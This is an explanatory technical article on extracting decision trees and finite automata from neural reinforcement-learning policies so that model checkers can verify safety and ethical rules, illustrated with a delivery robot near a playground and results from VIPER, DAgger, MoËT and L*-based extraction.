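# Extracting decision trees and finite automata from neural policies to check ethical rules

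## Neural policies, surrogates and model checking

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Training produces a policy, which maps situations to actions. For hard problems, engineers usually store the policy in a deep neural network, because a network can generalise across far more situations than anyone could list in a table. The policy then consists of many numerical weights, and nobody can tell by inspecting them whether the agent will break a rule in an untested situation.

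Formal verification proves properties of systems mathematically. One standard technique is model checking, in which an algorithm checks every state a formal model can reach and determines whether the model satisfies a logical formula. Deep networks are hard to represent in such models, so some researchers train a simpler model, either a decision tree or a finite-state machine, to imitate the network and run the model checker on that simpler model. The rule they check may be a safety requirement or an ethical one, such as keeping a machine away from places where children play.

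A neural policy is a trained network that maps observations, or histories of observations, to actions. Extraction builds a simpler model of the policy, called a surrogate, such as a decision tree or finite automaton. *ORCAID* (2026) describes an extraction method for policies with continuous actions. Its stated goal is a small surrogate whose actions stay close to those of a given network, and it measures the surrogate's task performance separately.

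In an invented example, a delivery robot comes to a junction where a short route leads through a playground and a long route leads around it. A neural policy picks the route. Engineers have extracted a small decision tree from that policy, and the tree takes the short route whenever the battery is below 20%, which happens on 4% of visits to the junction. On the long route, the robot still strays into the playground with probability 0.5%. The operator's rule limits the probability of entering the playground to at most 5% per visit.

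### Policies and the environments they act in

To prove anything about the robot's behaviour, engineers need an environment model, a formal description of how the world responds to the robot's actions. The usual choice is a Markov decision process, or MDP. *COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) defines an MDP as a finite set of states with an initial state, a finite set of actions, a reward function, labels that mark states with propositions such as "playground", and a transition function that gives the probability of every possible next state for each state and action. For the robot, this function would give a 0.5% probability that taking the action "long route" at the junction ends in the playground.

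An MDP leaves the choice of action open. Once a policy fixes every choice, only the transitions are random, and the MDP becomes the induced Markov chain. Gross illustrates this with a small model. In the first state, action a0 leads to the goal with probability 0.3 and to an intermediate state with probability 0.7, while action a1 leads to the intermediate state with probability 0.4 and to a dead end with probability 0.6. The intermediate state leads to the goal with probability 0.8 and to the dead end with probability 0.2. The probability of reaching the goal therefore depends on the policy, and is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.86 if the policy plays a0 first and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 if it plays a1 first.

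Agents often cannot observe the full state. A partially observable MDP, or POMDP, adds an observation function that assigns an observation to each state and may assign the same one to several states. A robot with a camera and no map may receive the same image at two different junctions. The best action can then depend on what happened earlier. Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, illustrate this with road junctions. A car at a traffic light needs no memory because the colour of the light determines whether to go, but at a junction with stop signs it has to keep count of the cars that arrived before it.

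### Trees and finite-state controllers

A decision tree is a policy written as nested tests. Evaluation starts at the root, each internal node compares one feature of the observation with a threshold, and the branches end in leaves that hold actions. The route from root to leaf is the decision path. The robot's tree has one test, "battery below 20%?", and two leaves. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) chose trees because they can grow to represent very complex policies and their rigid structure makes them easy to verify. Each leaf covers a region of the state space with straight edges, which standard solvers can handle directly.

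A tree of this kind has no memory, so when the task requires memory, the surrogate is a finite-state controller, a finite-state machine that takes in observations and outputs actions. *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (Carr, Jansen and Topcu, 2020) defines it by four parts: a finite set of memory nodes, an initial node, an action mapping that turns the current node and observation into a probability distribution over actions, and a memory update that selects the next node. For the car at the stop signs, each node could represent the number of cars still ahead of it.

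Carr and colleagues also give an example in which adding a second node lets a controller meet its requirement. Three states all give the observation "blue", and the agent must reach a target state with probability at least 0.9. A controller with one node can only choose "up" or "down" with fixed probabilities whenever it receives "blue". A controller with two nodes can satisfy the requirement by alternating between the two actions. It plays "up" in the first node and moves to the second, where it plays "down" and moves back.

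Combining a finite-state controller with a POMDP again yields an induced Markov chain. Each state of the chain pairs an environment state with a memory node, so 1,000 environment states and 10 memory nodes give at most 10,000 chain states. The chain stays finite, and a model checker can handle it.

### Formulas about time

Rules about behaviour concern whole runs of a system, so engineers write them in temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic with operators for time. They mostly use three of these operators.

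| Operator | Symbol | When it holds on a run | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| eventually | ◇ or F | the condition is true at some point | the robot reaches the customer's door |
| always | □ or G | the condition is true at every point | the robot is outside the playground |
| until | U | the first condition stays true up to a point where the second becomes true | the robot waits at the kerb until the light is green |

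"Always" and "eventually" can be defined in terms of each other. For example, the robot is always outside the playground exactly when it does not eventually enter it. An "until" formula is false on a run where its second condition never comes true. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe how this mattered for Alice, a driverless car built at the California Institute of Technology. Its specification required that the car go into its disabled mode only after receiving a disable command. "Not disabled until the command arrives" would have been false on every trip without such a command, so the formula has a second clause that also accepts runs on which the car is never disabled.

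In a random environment, requiring a rule to hold always is often too strict. Probabilistic Computation Tree Logic (PCTL) instead lets a rule limit the probability of an event. The robot's rule becomes P≤0.05(◇ playground), meaning that the probability of ever entering the playground is at most 5%. A bounded version of "eventually" covers only a given number of steps from the start, which suits tasks with a fixed horizon H, the number of decision steps in an episode. Some ethical rules concern what an agent ought to bring about, and researchers express these in deontic logic, the logic of obligation.

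### Why the network itself is hard to check

Checking even one decision can take a lot of computation. In *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) give the example of a robot with an obstacle straight ahead, whose policy must not select "forward" for any sensor reading within a given range of noise. The range contains infinitely many readings, so they can't all be tested one by one. An exact solver has to reason about the network's internal structure. This problem is NP-hard, and in the worst case the computation time grows exponentially with the size of the network.

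Bastani and colleagues measured the difference on the video game Pong by computing how far each of five game states could shift before the policy changed its action. The computation took just under 2.9 seconds per state for a tree of 769 nodes. Reluplex, then a leading verifier for networks, took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the states and had not finished the fifth after an hour. The comparison is loose, because the tree was not extracted from the network tested, and verifiers have improved a lot since 2018. Marzari and colleagues report that newer tools that propagate bounds through the network scale much better than exact solvers but sometimes return no definite answer.

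Checking single decisions also misses their consequences. The policy's actions determine which situations come up next, and small errors can build up over a long run into a violation that no single step reveals. Recurrent networks are even harder to check, because they store their memory of past observations in a hidden state, a vector of real numbers, and safety depends on which hidden states can arise. According to Marzari and colleagues, standard approximations include hidden states that no real history could produce, which leads to false alarms.

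A network can also be checked directly, without a surrogate. When the environment model is finite and the policy has no memory, a program can start from the initial state, query the network for its action, add the possible next states and repeat until no new ones appear. This produces the exact Markov chain that the network induces. Gross did this for a policy that schedules repairs on three bridges and found a 3.5% probability of a safety violation over 20 years, when the best achievable probability was 0%. The deterioration rates were artificial, so the figure does not describe the risk to real bridges. The case for a surrogate is therefore strongest when the environment has continuous states, the network has a memory, or people need to read the policy as well as check it.

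### From network to verdict

Extraction starts with a trained network whose weights are fixed. Engineers run the network, record what it does in each situation it encounters, and fit a tree or a controller to the record. For a recurrent network, they also have to compress its continuous memory into a finite number of nodes. The resulting surrogate is a complete policy that can select an action wherever the network could.

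On its own, though, the surrogate proves very little. Carr and colleagues make this point about controllers, and it also applies to the robot's tree, which contains only the 20% threshold. The environment model has to supply the facts about the world, namely that the battery falls below this threshold on 4% of visits and that the long route goes wrong with probability 0.5%. Engineers often write that model in PRISM, a language in which each command consists of a condition, an action, and the possible outcomes with their probabilities.

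Once the surrogate and the environment model are combined into an induced Markov chain, model checking needs only a formula. The operator sets the 5% in the robot's formula by deciding how much risk to accept, rather than deriving it from the tree or the environment. Model checking cannot show whether that decision was right.

A model checker such as Storm then explores the chain and returns either whether the formula holds or the exact probability. If the formula fails, the checker can usually supply a counterexample, a run or set of runs that breaks the rule. Counterexamples are often the most useful result. On Alice, one showed that an early version of the driving software could fail to change state after an emergency-stop command. The team then changed the software to queue these commands and process them one at a time. Carr and colleagues feed counterexamples back into the pipeline by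 either giving the controller more memory nodes or retraining the network.

A well-known weakness of model checking is "state explosion", in which the number of states multiplies with every variable that engineers add to the model. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues stress a second limit that is easier to forget, which is that a guarantee applies to the model and not to the actual system. If engineers set the rate of low battery in the model at 4% of the robot's visits, but the actual rate in winter is 10%, the verdict does not apply to winter.

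### Replacing the network, or auditing it

The value of the verdict depends on which policy the engineers deploy. They can deploy the surrogate instead of the network. Bastani and colleagues do this with trees extracted by their algorithm, VIPER. In *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) do it with controllers, which they extract from a trained recurrent network and evaluate in Storm. They do so because computing the exact value of a recurrent policy is generally intractable, since its memory can take infinitely many values, whereas a controller's value can be computed from a finite Markov chain. When the surrogate is deployed, the network is only a means of producing it, so differences between the two don't matter as long as the surrogate performs its task adequately and passes the check.

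The other use is auditing, in which the network stays in service and the surrogate is used to find out what the network does. The essay *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box* (2020) treats the extracted model as a "scientific instrument" and a companion to the deployed black box. It names fidelity, the closeness of surrogate to network, as the right measure of the model's quality. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) uses a tree extracted from an agent to help explain the agent's behaviour. Some audit models could not replace the network. For example, the trees in *Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations* (2022) predict the responses of individual neurons, and they take as input the true state of the environment, which the deployed policy does not receive.

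The literature does not always distinguish between extracting a model to audit a black box and extracting one to replace it. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) traces a similar division, between understanding a black box's predictions and obtaining a more readable predictor, to earlier work on rule extraction. Its review of methods for tree ensembles found that they report predictive performance and neglect fidelity, which is how closely the extracted model matches the original. That is defensible when the extracted model will replace the original, but an audit needs fidelity because its findings apply to the original only to the extent that the two models agree.

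A result from Bastani and colleagues shows that a tree can be a sound replacement for a network and still mislead someone auditing that network. They checked a tree for a simplified version of Pong and found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle oscillated and could miss it. They added one node to the tree, ran the check again and proved that the repaired tree never loses, at least within the model of the game. The original network had never had that fault, and the researchers noted that they had no way of knowing whether it had others. An auditor who relied on the first tree would have reported a fault that the network didn't have, and the proof for the repaired tree doesn't apply to the network.

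The delivery robot's operator faces the same choice. If the operator deploys the tree, the verdict applies to the policy that will pick the route. If the operator keeps the network, it may sometimes send the robot through the playground when the battery is nearly full and the tree would take the long way round.

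## Extracting a decision tree from a network

The simplest way to get a tree for the delivery robot is to record the network's observations and actions, then fit a tree that predicts the action from the observation. Researchers call this behaviour cloning. Most later methods, including VIPER, work the same way but change which states they record or how much each state counts in the fit.

### Fitting a tree to recorded behaviour

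The usual fitting algorithm is CART (classification and regression trees), from 1984. CART starts with all the records in one node and tries splitting them in two on every feature and threshold. It keeps the split that makes the two groups most uniform, then splits each group the same way until the tree reaches a size limit or every leaf holds a single action. Each leaf takes the most common action among its records. A standard measure of uniformity is the Gini index, 1 − Σp², where each p is the share of one action among the records in a node. The index is zero when all the records in a node have the same action.

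Suppose the record covers 100 visits to the junction, and the network took the short route on the four visits when the battery was below 20%. The Gini index of the whole record is 1 − 0.96² − 0.04² ≈ 0.077, and a split at 20% battery reduces it to zero. If the engineers stopped CART before that split, the tree would have one leaf, "long route". It would match 96% of the record and miss every trip on the short route.

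Plain imitation can produce a close copy if the tree has suitable inputs. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, used it on networks that steer teams of drones towards three targets on a 20-by-20 grid. For each drone, they recorded 100,000 state-action pairs and fitted a CART tree of depth 15, with about 1,800 internal nodes. With five drones, the trees chose the same action as the network on 97.9% of held-out pairs. Trees of the same depth given only the drones' 14 raw readings reached 78.2%. The difference came from 50 hand-designed features, such as the distance to the nearest target. A tree that tests one coordinate at a time needs many splits to approximate a distance, because a distance combines several coordinates.

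Agreement rose from 91.2% at depth 10 to 97.9% at depth 15. Increasing the depth to 20 added only 0.4 percentage points and gave a tree with about 4,200 internal nodes.

### Errors that compound

Held-out pairs test the tree on the kind of states it was fitted to, but when the tree controls the robot, its own actions determine which states come next. Suppose the network always keeps the robot in the middle of the pavement, so the record contains no states on the grass verge. If the tree steers slightly wide at one bend, the robot ends up on the verge. The tree wasn't fitted to any states there, so its next action may take the robot further from the pavement.

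Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) bound this effect in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Suppose each step costs between 0 and 1, and on the states the expert visits, the copy chooses a different action from the expert with probability ε. Over a horizon of H steps, the copy's total cost can exceed the expert's by up to H²ε, because the first mistake can come at any step and every step after it can go wrong too. With H = 20 and ε = 1%, a copy that never drifted would make 0.2 mistakes per episode on average, while the bound allows an excess cost of 4. The bound is tight, since on some tasks the cost does grow with the square of the horizon.

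Their remedy is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The first round is plain imitation. In each later round, the engineers run the copy, label every state it reached with the action the expert would have taken, add these examples to the dataset and refit the copy to all the data so far. Finally, they keep the copy that performs best in validation. If a tree drives the robot onto the verge, the network supplies the action that leads back to the pavement, and the next tree is trained on that example. Ross and colleagues used a human driver as the expert in one of their tests, a racing game. A trained network is a more convenient expert because engineers can query it in any state with almost no effort.

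DAgger reduces the excess cost to roughly u·H·ε, where ε is the error on the states that the successive copies visit and u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the expert's later costs. If the expert can recover from any mistake within a few steps, u stays small and the excess grows only in proportion to H. But some mistakes are irreversible. In cart-pole, a standard test in which a controller pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole, one bad push can forfeit all future reward. In such tasks u grows with H, and the excess can again be quadratic in H.

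### VIPER step by step

DAgger gives every disagreement with the expert equal weight. A trained network often comes with a Q-function, which can be used to work out which disagreements matter. Q(s,a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows the network, and V(s) is the total it can expect if it follows the network from s onwards. VIPER, the algorithm of Bastani and colleagues, uses both Q and V. Its inputs are the environment, the network, the Q-function, a number of rounds N and a number of episodes per round M.

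1. Start with an empty dataset, and use the network itself as the first policy.
2. Run the latest policy for M episodes, and pair every state it visits with the action the network would take there.
3. Add these pairs to the dataset and keep all the earlier ones.
4. Draw a new training set from the dataset, picking each pair with probability proportional to V(s) − min Q(s,a), where the minimum runs over all available actions.
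5. Fit a new tree to this training set with CART.
6. After N rounds of steps 2 to 5, return the tree that performs best in validation.

Only step 4 is new compared with DAgger. The weight V(s) − min Q(s,a) is the reward lost by taking the worst action in a state instead of following the network. Suppose following the network is worth 10 both at the robot's junction and on an empty stretch of pavement, but the worst action is worth 2 at the junction and 9.9 on the pavement. The weights are then 8 and 0.1, so CART receives a recorded junction state 80 times as often as a recorded pavement state. On average, this has the same effect as multiplying the penalty for an error at the junction by 80, without changing CART itself.

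Some training methods adjust the network's action probabilities directly and produce no Q-function. For these methods, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of each action's probability instead. A state then has a high weight when one of the actions has a probability near zero.

The weights depend on the reward used in training, so they may be low for the decisions that an ethical rule covers. If the robot's reward counted only delivery time, and the two routes took almost equally long, the junction would have a low weight even though one of the routes crosses a playground. VIPER would then be unlikely to use many nodes to represent the choice of route, which could make the tree less useful for checking the rule.

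### The bound, and why it doesn't cover CART

Bastani and colleagues prove the following bound on the performance of the extracted policy:

J(tree) ≤ J(network) + H·ε + Õ(1)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| J | the cost of a policy from the initial state, defined as minus its expected total reward, so that lower is better |
| tree | one of the N policies from the successive rounds; the theorem guarantees that at least one of them satisfies the bound |
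| network | the policy that supplies the actions to imitate |
| H | the horizon, which the paper writes as T |
| ε | the lowest average loss that any single policy of the chosen type achieves on the states visited over all N rounds, where a disagreement in state s counts in proportion to V(s) − min Q(s,a) |
| Õ(1) | a remainder that does not grow with H, apart from logarithmic factors |

The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ, for any δ chosen in advance. The number of rounds must grow with H², log(1/δ) and the square of the largest possible loss.

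The proof first establishes an exact identity. At each state the tree visits, its action reduces expected reward by V(s) − Q(s,a), and these reductions, summed over an episode and averaged over episodes, equal J(tree) − J(network). The proof then uses the theory behind DAgger to show that the loss on the states the tree visits can't be much larger than the training loss ε. The factor u from DAgger's bound no longer appears, because the weights inside ε already account for it. If the tree agrees with the network in the critical states, ε is small and the lost reward grows at most in proportion to H, whereas DAgger's bound can stay quadratic in H no matter how well the copy does in those states.

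The theorem applies to an idealised version of the algorithm, called Q-DAgger, which minimises a convex loss (one that is bowl-shaped, with no false minima). The theory requires a learner whose average loss over many rounds approaches that of the best fixed policy in hindsight. Bastani and colleagues point out that no such learner exists for decision trees, because the loss for trees isn't convex. As a heuristic, VIPER refits the tree with CART in each round. CART chooses each split without looking ahead, so it can miss the best tree of a given size, which is the tree ε refers to. The number of rounds also differs between theory and practice, since the Pong experiment used only 80.

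Even where the theorem applies, it limits only how much reward the tree loses. A tree can earn as much reward as the network and still break a rule that the reward doesn't measure. Checking how often the tree agrees with the network isn't a safe substitute either, because the worse of two policies can have the higher agreement.

### How large the trees are

The 2018 results show how much the weighting can reduce the size of the tree. In Atari Pong, where the maximum reward is 21, Bastani and colleagues looked for the smallest tree from each method that reached a given reward.

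| Reward in Pong | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

Larger trees are slower to check as well as harder to read. Computing how far a game state could shift before the policy changed its action took 36 to 40 seconds for the large DAgger tree and under 3 seconds for the smaller VIPER tree. The network receives images of the screen, but both trees receive seven numbers extracted from those images, such as the position and speed of the ball, so anyone who uses such a tree also has to trust the extraction.

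On easier tasks, small trees were enough for full reward, with three nodes in cart-pole and 31 in the simplified Pong game. On half-cheetah, a simulated running robot whose joints need continuous forces, the tree grew to 9,757 nodes and earned a reward of 4,014, about 96% of the network's 4,189. A program can process a tree of that size, but a person could not predict the robot's behavior by reading it.

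### Slanted boundaries and graded mistakes

CART trees can grow large partly because each node tests a single feature, so every boundary runs parallel to an axis. *MoËT* (Vasic, Petrovic and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with a square grid in which the agent should go left below the diagonal and right above it. A tree has to approximate the diagonal with a staircase, and VIPER needed 9 nodes on a 5-by-5 grid and 21 on a 10-by-10 grid. The paper's own method, "mixture of expert trees", solved every grid using three nodes. It puts a linear function called a gate in front of several small trees. The gate computes a weighted sum of the features for each tree and converts the sums into probabilities that determine how much each tree contributes to the decision.

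The algorithm alternates between training the trees and training the gate. It first holds the gate fixed and fits each tree to all the records, weighting each record by that tree's current share of responsibility for it. It then adjusts the gate so that each record goes more often to the tree that predicts it best. This procedure replaces the CART step in VIPER. For verification, Vasic and colleagues use a "hard" version in which only the most probable tree decides. That tree always has the largest weighted sum, so a solver needs to compare only linear expressions.

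In cart-pole, a MoËT model with two one-leaf trees and a gate matched the network's action more than 99% of the time, compared with 97% for a VIPER tree of depth 6, and both earned full reward. The MoËT model pushes the cart right whenever a weighted sum of four measurements exceeds −1, so its whole policy is one inequality. Both methods also earned full reward in Pong, where the MoËT models again agreed more closely with the network. Results were mixed on mountain car, in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill, and some VIPER trees were still among the best models. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) ranks hard MoËT above VIPER on both fidelity and reward, but omits the ties in reward and the mixed results on mountain car.

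The extra flexibility makes verification slower. Checking a cart-pole policy took 5.5 to 11.7 seconds with two trees and up to 336 seconds with eight.

In Lunar Lander, where a craft has to land gently, the best hard mixture scored over 260 and the best VIPER tree around 215, while the network they imitated scored 190.9. The higher scores are useful to anyone who wants to deploy the tree, but they should worry an auditor, because a surrogate that does so much better than its network must behave differently from it somewhere.

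Li, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion*, raise a related problem with DAgger and VIPER. Early trees reach states that the network would never reach, and the records from those states then affect the final tree. Their method, Dpic, uses only states from the network's own runs and changes the criterion for splitting nodes. It scores each action by its advantage, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), which is the reward gained or lost by taking that action once and then following the network. VIPER weights whole states and counts every wrong action in a state as equally wrong, whereas Dpic penalizes wrong actions more heavily the more reward they lose.

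Like VIPER's proof, Dpic uses the fact that a tree's total loss equals the sum of its negative advantages over the states it visits, but Dpic sums over the states the network visits instead. This is reasonable only if the two sets of states are similar, which is likely for a large tree that copies the network closely and doubtful for a small one. Li and colleagues therefore add a second version with a fixed extra penalty for every disagreement with the network.

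The researchers compared the approach with plain imitation and two other methods on three control tasks, using trees of six sizes from 1 to 63 nodes. Some version of Dpic had the highest average reward in 15 of the 18 settings. This count somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because it combines the results of four versions and the researchers chose the size of the extra penalty by looking at the rewards.

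Their Pong experiment is more useful to an auditor. With trees limited to a size of 80, Dpic earned about as much reward as VIPER, but the states it visited were much closer to the network's. By a standard measure, the distance from the network's distribution of states was 0.087 for Dpic and 0.345 for VIPER. A version of VIPER that used only the network's own runs copied the network about as faithfully as Dpic but earned a reward of −7.6, compared with 21 for Dpic.

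### Extraction since 2025

Recent work still relies heavily on these algorithms. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* fits its trees with DAgger. *Making Teams and Influencing Agents* (2025) builds on VIPER in a setting with several agents. Each tree imitates the traffic-light controller of one junction, for example along a corridor of seven junctions in Ingolstadt, Germany.

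Newer measurements also make the 2018 half-cheetah result look less typical. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) extracted trees of at most 1,024 leaves from networks for ten tasks. On most of the simpler tasks, the trees scored close to their networks. On half-cheetah, the tree scored 5,023 and the network 8,898. On Walker2d, a simulated walking robot, the tree scored 1,815 and the network 3,917. Ringer and Tokic say the size limit is probably the reason. The 2018 tree had nearly five times as many leaves and imitated a much weaker network, so the two studies don't conflict. Together they suggest that on hard control tasks, a tree small enough to read is often a poor copy of its network.

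Ringer and Tokic then shrink the trees. Their most successful method runs the tree, counts how often each node is used, removes the least-used nodes and measures the reward again. It undoes any removal that lowers the reward by more than a set tolerance. On a version of Lunar Lander with continuous controls, this cut a tree from 1,024 leaves to 32, while its reward fell from 236.5 to 206.4. The reward did not fall steadily, and an intermediate tree with 121 leaves earned only 136.8, but rewards varied so much between episodes that single figures mean little.

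Pruning of this kind can remove the behavior that an ethical check is meant to find. The robot's tree uses its low-battery branch on only 4% of visits, which makes that branch the first candidate for removal. If taking the long route reduces reward only slightly even on a low battery, the safeguard will not prevent the removal. The pruned tree then always takes the long route, so model checking reveals only that route's 0.5% risk of straying into the playground. This is an improvement if the operator deploys the pruned tree, but if the network stays in service, it will still take the short route on a low battery, and that behavior will have gone unchecked.

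*Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (2025) questions whether imitation is the right way to obtain a small tree. It notes that a small tree performs poorly when it has to copy a complex policy, because it uses its few nodes to represent the wrong details. The alternative is to use the environment model to search for a good small tree directly. Trees also aren't always the best small model. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) compared several types of simple policy extracted from the same networks. Trees tended to do best on Atari games described by their objects, while small neural networks tended to do best on classic control tasks such as cart-pole.

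Training a tree by reinforcement learning, with no network to copy, used to work badly. When Bastani and colleagues tried an older method of this kind on cart-pole, it reached a reward of only 104.3 out of 200 after 200,000 episodes. The main obstacle is that a tree's choices change in jumps, whereas reinforcement learning usually improves a policy through many small adjustments. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) introduced SYMPOL, which avoids this problem by fitting trees with gradient descent, the step-by-step method that also trains networks. SYMPOL optimises the tree with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, and needs no change to the rest of the training set-up. The thesis *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) adds that stable training required adjusting the amount of experience collected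 and the batch size as learning progressed.

The "information loss" in the first title is what a policy can lose in conversion from one form to another. SYMPOL avoids this loss because the tree it trains is already the final policy. That suits an operator who is free to choose what to deploy. An auditor examining a network already in service still needs extraction, since a tree trained independently would provide no information about that network. Some network architectures can be converted exactly into trees, but training a tree to imitate the network produces only an approximation.

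## Extracting a finite-state machine from a network with memory

A recurrent network can output different actions for the same observation, depending on its hidden state. A decision tree has no memory, so it can't reproduce this behavior.

Suppose the delivery robot's network doesn't receive the battery level. A warning light flashes once when the battery falls below 20%, well before the junction, and the flash leaves a trace in the hidden state. At the junction, the observation is the same whether or not the light has flashed. A tree therefore sends both cases to the same leaf, "long route", and is wrong on every trip where the robot takes the short route. A bigger tree or a longer record wouldn't help, because the two cases have identical inputs. Engineers could add the last few observations to the inputs, but that works only if those observations always include the flash.

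In the example from Carr and colleagues where three states all look "blue", an agent that plays "up" at every "blue" reaches the target with probability 1/3, below the required 0.9. In *Task-Aware Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2021) add three sample runs for a recurrent network to learn from. A network trained on these runs plays "up" with probability 0.67 at the first "blue". If it sees "blue" again after playing "up", it always plays "down". A controller with two memory nodes can reproduce both choices, which a tree can't.

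The hard part of extraction is deciding what the machine's nodes should be. The network's hidden states almost never repeat exactly, so the procedure must group similar hidden states, or histories, into nodes.

### Rounding the hidden state

In *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018) round the hidden state to a short code. Their method, quantized bottleneck insertion, uses autoencoders. An autoencoder consists of an encoder network that compresses an input and a decoder network that reconstructs the input from the compressed version.

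1. Run the trained network and record its hidden state at every step, along with the features it computes from each observation.
2. Train an autoencoder on the hidden states. Its encoder has B output units, and each unit rounds its value to −1, 0 or 1. Train another autoencoder on the features if the observations are continuous.
3. Insert the autoencoders into the network, so that each hidden state has to pass through its rounded code before the next step can use it.
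4. If performance drops, train the combined network further until its action probabilities match those of the original.
5. Run the combined network. Every distinct code that occurs becomes a memory node, and a table records which node followed each pair of node and observation.
6. Merge all nodes that behave identically, and all observations that have the same effect in every node.

Step 2 needs two adjustments. Rounding has zero slope almost everywhere, which would stop gradient descent, so training computes gradients as if the rounding weren't there. The usual activation function, tanh, is steep around zero, so units rarely take the value 0. Koul and colleagues replace it with 1.5 tanh(x) + 0.5 tanh(−3x), which is flat around zero.

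With B units there are at most 3^B codes. For B = 64 that is more than 10^30, but a network trained to play Pong used only 373 of them. Merging these produced a machine with three nodes and ten observations that still earned the maximum score.

Koul and colleagues also tested the method on tasks for which they knew the smallest correct machine. On a family of artificial tasks that require different kinds of memory, they recovered that machine in 11 of 12 settings. A larger B sometimes gave a smaller machine. One task was to accept strings with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s, which requires four nodes. The method found the four-node machine with B = 16, but with B = 8 it produced 115 nodes and was right on only 96% of strings, probably because the coarser code merged hidden states that the network kept apart.

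The extracted machines also show how a network uses its memory. In the Pong machine, each observation leads to the same node whatever the previous node was, so the policy needs no memory and a tree would have been enough. The Bowling machine has only one observation. It plays an opening sequence of actions and then repeats a loop, without using the screen. Koul and colleagues note that this is hard to notice by watching the game.

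Results on Breakout were much worse. The network scored 773 and the extracted machines between 377 and 423. After clearing the first board, the player has to press the fire button to continue, and the machine Koul and colleagues examined never pressed it. They attributed this to poor reconstruction of hidden states in a rare part of the game, even though they had added random actions to the recorded runs for variety. An autoencoder minimises its average error, so it can have a low error overall and still reconstruct a few unusual states badly. If it gives the robot's hidden states after a flash the same code as the others, the surrogate will not include the short route.

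The transition table is also incomplete, because it holds only transitions that occurred in the recorded runs. This matters for model checking because the environment model may allow an observation that never followed a given node in those runs. The cell is then empty, and the engineers have to decide what the controller does in that case.

### Querying the network

Recorded runs contain only the histories that happened to occur. If engineers can feed the network any sequence, they can choose the most informative histories. Dana Angluin's L* algorithm, from 1987, does this systematically. It learns a finite automaton, a finite-state machine that accepts or rejects sequences of symbols, from the answers to two kinds of query. A membership query checks whether the target accepts a particular sequence. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed automaton matches the target on all sequences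 and, if it doesn't, returns a counterexample, a sequence on which the two differ.

*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) uses a trained recurrent network as the target. The robot's choice at the junction fits this scheme if "accept" means that the network takes the short route. Here w stands for a step with a flash and p for a step of plain pavement. L* keeps a table of membership results and works as follows.

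1. L* queries the empty sequence, p and w. The network takes the long route after the first two and the short route after w, so w needs a state of its own.
2. L* extends w by one symbol and queries wp and ww. The network takes the short route after both, so neither needs a new state.
3. Every sequence in the table now matches a known state. L* proposes an automaton with two states, "no flash so far" and "flash seen", and submits it as an equivalence query.
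4. If a counterexample comes back, L* takes an ending from it and tests that ending after every sequence in the table. Sequences that looked the same may now give different results, and each new pattern of results becomes a new state.

Membership queries are easy, because the engineers only have to run the network on the sequence. The equivalence query is harder. Suppose the trace of the flash fades from the hidden state, and after 20 steps of plain pavement the network goes back to the long route. The correct automaton then has 21 states, one for "no flash" and 20 to count the steps since the last flash. The two-state proposal is wrong, but it matches the network on every sequence with fewer than 20 steps after the flash. Testing can't safely stop at any length, because the hidden state can take infinitely many values and a difference may appear only in longer sequences.

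Weiss and colleagues therefore approximate the equivalence query. They divide the space of hidden states into regions, starting with just one, and treat each region as a state of a second, rougher automaton. The algorithm explores this rough automaton and the L* proposal together, feeding both the same symbols. Whenever they conflict, it runs the network on the conflicting sequences. If the proposal is wrong, L* receives a counterexample. If the rough automaton is wrong, the algorithm splits the faulty region with a support vector machine, a classifier that fits a boundary between two groups of points, and restarts the comparison.

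The procedure checks every conflict against the network, so every counterexample is genuine and concrete inputs justify each state of the final automaton. When the comparison finds no conflict, the result may still be wrong, because the proposal and the rough automaton can agree while both differ from the network. Weiss and colleagues say that agreement doesn't establish equivalence. To make such false agreement less likely, they use an aggressive first split that creates many regions at once. The procedure recovered the original automaton exactly in 36 of 54 runs on networks trained to imitate small random automata. In one run, it stopped at a two-state automaton that matched the network poorly.

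Weiss and colleagues compared the region method with random testing on a network trained to recognise balanced brackets, which classified all of its roughly 44,600 training strings correctly. In 400 seconds, L* with random testing learned an automaton that handled brackets nested two deep and agreed with the network on 87% of the training strings. With the region method, L* learned an automaton that handled brackets nested eight deep and agreed with the network on 99.98% of the strings. The region method also found an unbalanced string that the network accepted.

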